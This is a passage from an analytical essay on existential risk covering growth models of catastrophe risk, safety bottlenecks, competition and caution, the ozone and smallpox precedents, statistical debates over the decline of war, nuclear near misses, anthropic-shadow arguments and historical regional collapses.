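Fear of rivals could do more damage than neglect. A commenter in a 2019 discussion of the model's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology to avoid being conquered, however much they consume. Greater wealth also lets them buy better weapons.

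### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that any civilisation might pass through a "time of perils", in which it can already destroy itself but hasn't yet learned restraint. On this view, risk is high now but will fall permanently to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

How much effort to put into preventing catastrophe today depends heavily on whether this is true. Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent. If the high risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent a century, the action is worth 160 extra centuries like the present one. If the high risk lasts twenty centuries, the action is worth only three, because something else will probably destroy humanity before the risk falls.

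The technology that makes the present dangerous will keep improving, so Thorstad asks why the risk should fall at all. He examines three possible reasons: people will become wiser, they will become richer, and they will settle other planets.

Thorstad complains that Sagan and Ord give few details about wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. But a country with 5 per cent of the world's people already has 5 per cent of the world's stake in survival, so uniting it with the rest would make survival at most twenty times as important to its government. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Voters would also probably reject a government far more patient than they are.

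Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is a fairly good reply to both points. Its government doesn't need to be unusually patient, because it discounts the future at 2 per cent a year, which makes a benefit a century away worth about a seventh of the same benefit now. Unity doesn't have to produce the whole fall in risk either. In the example of the 20 countries, it raises the chance of survival from 2 per cent to 65 per cent because growing wealth produces the rest of the fall.

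Thorstad calls the argument from wealth probably the best of the three, but makes several objections to an earlier version of the model. In that version, consumption drove the risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technologies such as engineered viruses and AI. Safety research can also create new dangers. A system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, so Ord thinks developing such a system might do more harm than good. And safety is a global public good, so each country would like the others to pay for it.

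The 2024 model largely meets the first objection. In this model, technology raises the hazard directly, and people can reduce it by not using what they have invented. Such restraint helps with a dangerous factory process, which is harmless until somebody builds the factory, but much less with the recipe for a virus, because a ban has to stop everybody who can read it. Dangers from safety research would make β smaller, and nobody knows whether β would still exceed α. On the public-good problem, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

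Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets at about the same time. But Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at 1 in 10,000, so removing them would hardly change his overall estimate of 1 in 6. Distance might give a colony time to shut out a virus from Earth. It would help less against a hostile AI or a war between planets.

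### Bottlenecks and widening gaps

In the variant of the growth model with independent safeguards, safety appears to take few resources, because six safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in a million.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give a reason to doubt that safeguards are ever that independent. Their argument concerns AI, but much of it applies to any technology that keeps getting more powerful. Safety depends on bottlenecks, such as the people who write the rules, the programmers who implement them, and the switches that cut the power. If all six safeguards rely on the same official to answer the telephone, and that official misses one call in a hundred, the system will fail at least one time in a hundred, even if engineers add more safeguards of the same kind.

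They also argue that safety gets harder to improve the closer it is to perfect, while causing damage takes no precision. In darts, for example, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.

Together, these points suggest that no amount of spending can reduce the hazard below some minimum. This would rule out surviving for ever, but if the minimum were low enough, few people would say that damping had failed.

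Their other argument is more troubling because it applies even if safety keeps pace with power on average. Both will fluctuate, and the temporary gaps between them will widen as they grow. Suppose power and safety are always equal on average, each varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and catastrophe follows if power ever exceeds safety by 300 units.

| Average level of both | Typical gap | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
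|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | Practically zero |
| 500 | 71 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 141 | 1 in 59 |
| 2,000 | 283 | 1 in 7 |

In this table, safety grows twentyfold and never falls behind on average, but the world still goes from complete security to likely disaster within a decade.

The result assumes that the harm a civilisation can absorb stays at 300 units, as in the fixed case of the clock, instead of growing with power. It also assumes that the fluctuations stay at 10 per cent. If safety came from a hundred measures that varied independently, its total would vary by only about 1 per cent, and the same would be true of power if it came from a hundred independent sources. The table is therefore most worrying at the bottlenecks, where everything depends on a few machines or a few people.

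Cappelen and colleagues conclude that safety measures can make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher, so the fall would kill her instead of breaking her ankle. Similarly, a river wall that stops small floods may encourage people to build houses behind it, and then a flood that tops the wall drowns many more people.

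Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise. The weakest one is surely that the fall is certain. In air travel, safety has improved faster than power has grown. More than 2,000 people died in airliner accidents in 1972. In 2019 airlines carried about ten times as many passengers, often in much larger aircraft, and fewer than 300 died. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't cover aircraft maintenance. Aviation could improve so much partly because each crash killed at most a few hundred people and investigators could work out what had gone wrong, whereas nobody could use a catastrophe that ended civilisation to make it safer.

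### Does competition punish caution?

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* argues that a civilisation may fail to protect itself even when it knows exactly what is coming. Suppose everyone has excellent evidence that the monster Cthulhu will wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spend a large but affordable sum on stopping him. The paper expects them to fail. A leader who pays for the defence has less to spend on industry, the army or popular welfare, and so falls behind a leader who doesn't. Somebody who correctly foresees a danger ten years away spends nine of those years at a disadvantage.

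Competition sometimes rewards protection. Animals evolved immune systems because infections are common and usually survivable, so the animals with better defences left more offspring. The essay argues that existential threats can't lead to better defences in this way, because they happen too rarely and leave no survivors to learn from them. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the people who ignore the danger would become more intelligent too.

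How far a cautious country falls behind its rivals depends on what it gives up for safety. Suppose two countries would each grow at 2 per cent a year, and one spends 1 per cent of its output on survival. If the money comes out of consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, that country's people are slightly poorer than they might have been, but its industry and army needn't be any smaller. If the spending instead slows its growth to 1.8 per cent, its economy will be 18 per cent smaller than its rival's after a century and half the size after about 350 years. Many safety measures are closer to the first case, but forgoing a powerful weapon or a very productive technology is much closer to the second.

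The essay also assumes that the losers disappear or lose their influence. This is often true of companies, but rich countries seldom vanish because a neighbour grows a little faster. Caution is no handicap when laws or treaties require it of everyone. A commenter cited the worldwide ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as an example of people solving a long-term global problem together. The author replied that this more hopeful picture could easily be right, but that a few threats without early warning signs would be enough to cause extinction.

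### Ozone and smallpox

The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

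Governments had few producers to deal with, and the benefits of cutting CFCs were unusually large relative to the cost. American officials estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. They thought cutting CFCs would have been well worth the cost even if no other country had done so, which in terms of the model means that a single country's share of the benefit was large enough to justify paying.

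The treaty also dealt with competition by restricting members' trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country couldn't gain much by refusing to join. Rich members later set up a fund to cover poorer members' costs. In 2018, scientists detected unexpected emissions of one banned chemical. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Those few years of cheating delayed the ozone layer's recovery slightly, but cheating for that long with an engineered virus might do much more harm.

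Works in Progress' *Securing posterity*, a plain-language version of Aschenbrenner's case for growth, credits innovation and growing wealth with the defeat of smallpox. Innovation deserves most of that credit. The campaign that eradicated the disease between 1967 and 1980 cost only about $300 million, and it succeeded in India and Ethiopia when both were very poor. By then, doctors had a freeze-dried vaccine that withstood heat and a forked needle that volunteers could learn to use in minutes.

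Smallpox also had traits that made it easier to eradicate. It infected only people, so it could not persist in animals. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, which allowed health workers to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Malaria had none of these traits. The World Health Organization began a far more expensive campaign to eradicate it in 1955 and gave up in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide.

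Paying for smallpox eradication was also in rich countries' interest. The United States was spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from a disease it no longer had, and it could stop once the virus was gone. The Cthulhu problem hardly arose, because the countries that paid got the savings within a few years.

These cases show that damping can outpace a danger, and that competition doesn't always prevent it. But the protection cost little for what it achieved, the harm was visible well before it became ruinous, and no government had to give up a military advantage. Biological weapons are a harder test. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine to poorer countries, and in 1972 it signed the treaty banning biological weapons. It then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, the programme's former deputy head, says it produced smallpox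 by the ton.

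## What the historical record can and cannot show

The Soviet Union never attacked anyone with the smallpox it made, so the programme adds nothing to any count of war deaths. Such counts don't measure how much harm people could do, which is the subject of the argument about growing capability. But if that argument is right, we might expect the worst wars to have become deadlier over the centuries.

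### Deaths and deaths per head

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected estimates for 565 conflicts of the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. The Second World War killed the most in absolute numbers, but the ranking is quite different when deaths are measured as a share of the people alive at the time.

| Conflict | Deaths (middle estimate) | Share of world population |
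|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 19% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 5% |
| First World War | 15 million | 0.9% |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3% |

The conflict on the list that killed the largest share of the world's population took place in third-century China, and its estimated toll would meet Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. But the deaths were spread over sixty years, and estimates for ancient China rely on tax censuses, which can overstate deaths because a collapsing state loses track of people who are still alive. Cirillo and Taleb think the figure for the later An Lushan rebellion could be ten times too high.

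In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen greatly over the centuries. Much of the debate since has been about the "long peace", the absence since 1945 of any war on the scale of the two world wars.

Cirillo and Taleb reply that the peace is too short to count as evidence. In their data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, any given sixty years has a 52 per cent chance of passing without one. Cirillo and Taleb also estimate that the true average toll of large wars is about twice the average in the record, because the worst wars are so rare that the record probably doesn't include one.

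### How long a peace has to last

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates a test, first published in 2018, of the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Among the bigger wars, those ten times as deadly are about three-tenths as common. Clauset classes the deadliest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

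To test whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset kept the date of every war but gave each one a size drawn at random from the whole list, and repeated this many times. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, at least one period was as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. On this test, the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from luck at the usual 95 per cent standard. If there were no large wars at all after 2003, it would reach that point only a few decades sooner.

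The 62 per cent is the chance of a quiet period anywhere in the record. The peace looks less ordinary if we consider only the 64 years after 1940. About 33 wars would begin in that time at the average rate, and if each has a one-in-four chance of being large, the chance of five or fewer large ones is 13 per cent. This figure is more relevant if 1945 was a special date; otherwise, the 62 per cent is. Nuclear weapons and the United Nations both arrived that year, but scholars noticed the peace before they settled on an explanation for it.

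Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, point out that failing to detect a change doesn't show that nothing changed. Of the 362 wars in their data up to 1945, two (about 0.6 per cent) were at least as large as the First World War. None of the 212 wars since then has come close. If the chance of a war that large had stayed the same, the probability of seeing none in 212 wars would be 28 per cent. If the chance had fallen to 1 in 10,000 per war, the probability would be 98 per cent. The record is therefore about 3.5 times as likely under the second assumption as under the first. This is some evidence of a decline, but a person who began with strong doubts could reasonably keep them.

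They also criticise Cirillo and Taleb for refusing to let other researchers examine their data, and for fitting one model to 2,000 years, which can hide a recent change. Suppose a coin is fair for 500 flips and then comes up heads only 30 per cent of the time for the next 65. The total would be about 270 heads, and the shortfall from the 282 expected of a fair coin could easily be luck. Someone who looked only at the last 65 flips would have reason to be suspicious, because they would see about 20 heads instead of 32.

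Whether war appears to have declined depends as much on the measure as on the test. When Spagat and van Weezel counted deaths per head, included civil wars and moved the break from 1945 to 1950, they could reject the hypothesis of no change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020), a later study of 570 wars, estimated the probability of a decline at 37 per cent at most for absolute deaths. For deaths per head, the probability was at least 66 per cent, with 1947 the most likely turning point.

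Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population because this assumes that everyone alive contributes equally to every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has also grown so fast that the division nearly always produces a decline. This is a good objection to using deaths per head to measure how warlike people are, but we do need to divide by population to estimate a person's chance of dying in a war or how close a war came to Bostrom's threshold.

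Even Clauset's result poses a problem for the pendulum argument. Between 1823 and 2003, armies went from muskets to hydrogen bombs. If the harm done in wars simply followed capability, wars should have become much larger, and a model in which nothing changes should fit the data badly, but it fits well. However, fat tails make a rise as hard to detect as a fall, so the test could also have missed a moderate increase in the danger.

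### Newer analyses

In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) searched for the dates at which the pattern of war deaths changed, rather than testing a date chosen in advance. They found breaks around 1910 and 1950, whether they used absolute deaths or deaths per head, and other possible breaks in the 1830s and 1994. This suggests an exceptionally violent forty years more than a steady decline over centuries.

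*Pi-Change* (2026) finds similar breaks at 1913 and 1946. But its method favours dates near those the user suggests, here 1914 and 1939, so the result adds little independent support. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) uses both battle deaths and the frequency of certain words in print to try to date the change more precisely. This works only if the language and the wars changed at the same time, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

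In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars become large through escalation. A war's deaths can rise tenfold or a hundredfold from one year to the next, and such jumps are about as likely as falls of the same size. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, but wars between states remain at risk of escalating, so even a small one could become very large.

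These small wars have become more common lately. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's yearly report, *Conflict trends*, counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from four in 2024. It also counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since 1946, and more than 255,000 deaths. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) gives a slightly lower toll of 244,600, the highest since 1994. Either figure is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with more than 500 in an average year of the Second World War.

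Pinker doesn't think we can estimate the chance of the very worst outcomes from war statistics, because the data at the extreme end are too scattered. "All we know," he writes in a passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, "is that very bad things can happen." The critic answers that this is reason enough to spend modest sums on preventing them.

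### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the yearly risk of nuclear use were a constant r, the chance of 81 years without any would be (1 − r)⁸¹. To find the risk that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of so clean a record, we solve

(1 − r)⁸¹ = 0.05

which gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6 per cent. The record therefore rules out any higher constant risk at 95 per cent confidence. (A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of clean years.) This does not mean that the risk has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3.6 per cent, which would also depend on what other evidence we have.

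| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of nuclear use in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

The historical record is consistent with nuclear use being either unlikely or almost certain over the next century. Ruling out a constant annual risk of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take 298 years without nuclear use, and ruling out 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000.

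The bound is weaker still if the risk changes over time. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that a record of survival then limits only the average risk over the period. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear use was 0.2 per cent for 76 years and then rose to 10 per cent for the last five. The chance of no nuclear use in all 81 years would still be 51 per cent, so such a record would be only weak evidence against a present risk of 10 per cent a year.

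In early 2024, Ord argued in *The Precipice Revisited* that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote *The Precipice*. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in two years with no replacement in sight. A foundation that provided about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear arms reduction had also stopped funding it. But much of the average risk may come from the early Cold War, in which case today's risk could be well below the average. The absence of a nuclear catastrophe so far is consistent with both views.

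### Near misses

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off and missile crews went on alert. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings.

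These cases show that a nuclear war could start by mistake, which nobody could learn from the fact that none has. They also reveal faults that people can fix. After 1979, for example, the United States built a separate site for testing its warning software.

Getting a probability from false alarms is much harder. The yearly risk they pose is the number of alarms per year multiplied by the chance that each one leads to war. Suppose there have been ten serious alarms in 81 years and none led to war. By the same method as before, this rules out a chance above 26 per cent per alarm, or 3.2 per cent a year. If there were a hundred alarms, the limit would be 3 per cent per alarm, or 3.6 per cent a year. Finding more alarms therefore barely changes the upper limit on the risk. To learn more, we have to judge how close each one came to war.

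Judgements of how close a false alarm came to causing a nuclear launch differ enormously. If Petrov had reported a real attack, other people would still have had to believe him before anyone launched a missile. If there were three such people, each with an even chance of believing the warning independently, the chance of a launch would have been 1 in 8. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it would have been 1 in 1,000. The chance would have been higher if all three had relied on the same satellite, because their doubts would not have been independent.

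The same facts can also support opposite conclusions. In both cases someone checked the warning and stopped the process, which may mean that the safeguards worked or that the right person happened to be on duty. The list of near misses is surely incomplete too, because governments keep them secret. The story of Arkhipov and the submarine B-59 became widely known only in 2002, forty years after it happened. Historians have studied the Cuban crisis in great detail, yet Ord's estimate for it still ranges from 10 to 50 per cent. Averaged over 81 years, that one crisis contributes between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent a year.

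### Why surviving asteroids says little about viruses

The record is far longer for natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate limits on the natural extinction rate from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. A constant rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would leave about a one in a million chance of surviving that long, so they all but rule out a rate that high. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would leave a 10 per cent chance, so the true rate is probably lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

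This method covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural dangers that nobody has thought of, because our ancestors would have been exposed to them too. But it covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen, so it leaves out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. If people have been able to make a certain virus for ten years, the relevant record is ten years long, and it rules out only a constant risk above 26 per cent a year. Some dangers are partly natural and partly new, such as a natural disease now spread by air travel.

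The bound also applies only to extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity could have happened many times in 200,000 years without ending the species.

### Can survivors trust their own survival?

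*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* notes that no observer can find that their own species has died out. Every observer therefore sees a history of survival, however dangerous the world has been. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the histories that nobody could observe an "anthropic shadow" and argued that they lead people to underestimate the risk of extinction.

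*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the worry with a toy model, to which we can add numbers. Suppose a certain catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of striking a planet, and observers appear on every planet it misses but on only a tenth of those it strikes. Out of 100 planets, we would expect observers on 50 that escaped the catastrophe and 5 that suffered it. Only 1 in 11 of the planets with observers would have the catastrophe in its past, although the true chance was 1 in 2.

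Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the claim that our estimates of risk are biased because only survivors can look back at the record. Comparing two theories shows why they might not be. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, 50 planets in 100 have observers with no catastrophe in their past, compared with 95 if the chance is 5 per cent. Finding ourselves on such a planet is therefore ordinary evidence for the lower risk, favouring it by almost 2 to 1.

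If we consider only the planets that have observers, the share with a clean past is 91 per cent on the first theory and over 99 per cent on the second, so a clean past favours the lower risk only slightly. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, a clean past would favour neither theory. Even then, this selection effect would only make our survival less reassuring, and would give us no reason to raise our estimate of the risk above what the other evidence supports.

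The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, our survival can still be evidence that the danger was low, even though we had to survive in order to ask about it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested how much the effect could distort their bound. Suppose species like ours typically died out within a thousand years, while the ability to do science took a million years to develop on average. The few species that developed it would have done so unusually quickly, and would look back on a history of only about a thousand years, whereas we look back on 200,000. In their simplest model, the effect changes the bounds by less than a factor of two, however long the ability usually takes to develop.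 The exception is a model in which it always takes the same very long time, so that no species can develop it early, and they find that implausible.

The anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because we can only observe a past that we survived, matters even less for the nuclear record. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them, so 81 years without one is real evidence that the risk is low, although the period is too short to prove much. The Moon's craters provide a further check on the asteroid record, because they would be there whether or not anyone had survived on Earth.

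### Collapses that stayed regional

No worldwide society has ever collapsed, so the nearest examples are regional. Around 1200 BC, several states that traded with one another across the eastern Mediterranean fell within about fifty years, including the Hittite empire, the palace kingdoms of Greece and the port of Ugarit. Egypt fought off an invasion from the sea and survived, but was weakened. Historians still disagree about how much drought, earthquakes, raids, revolts and lost trade each contributed. The collapse seems to have had no single decisive event, but the evidence is too thin to show whether earlier damage had made the last shocks fatal.

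People recovered, as they have from every regional collapse so far, but often with outside help. The Greeks lost writing for about 400 years and regained it by adapting an alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose cities had suffered less. The Eastern Roman Empire outlasted the Western by almost a thousand years and preserved many books that the West had lost. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have no neighbours to learn from, though they might still have libraries.

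Regions were also safer from one another. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a war in the Middle East could now draw in the whole world. But connected regions can also help one another. Suppose ten regions each grow 100 units of food a year and need 80. If one region loses half its harvest and has no trade, its people starve. If all ten share, each gets 95, which is enough. But if five regions lose half their harvests, sharing leaves each region with 75, and all ten go hungry instead of five. A connected world should therefore have fewer local famines but a greater chance of a global one. It would also get less warning, because the small disasters that might have alarmed people would be rarer.

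The Americas after 1492 are perhaps the best example of how connecting distant societies can cause a collapse. European ships, which had improved enough to make regular crossings possible, brought smallpox, measles and other diseases to people with no immunity. Together with war and forced labour, these diseases killed perhaps 50 million people by 1600, although historians dispute the figure. That would be about nine-tenths of the population of the Americas and a tenth of the world's. The epidemics caused most of the deaths, and hardly anyone intended them. No single outbreak, battle or decision caused more than part of the toll. Columbus's first crossing is the only real candidate for a decisive event, but contact didn't depend on him, since a Portuguese fleet bound for India reached Brazil in 1500.
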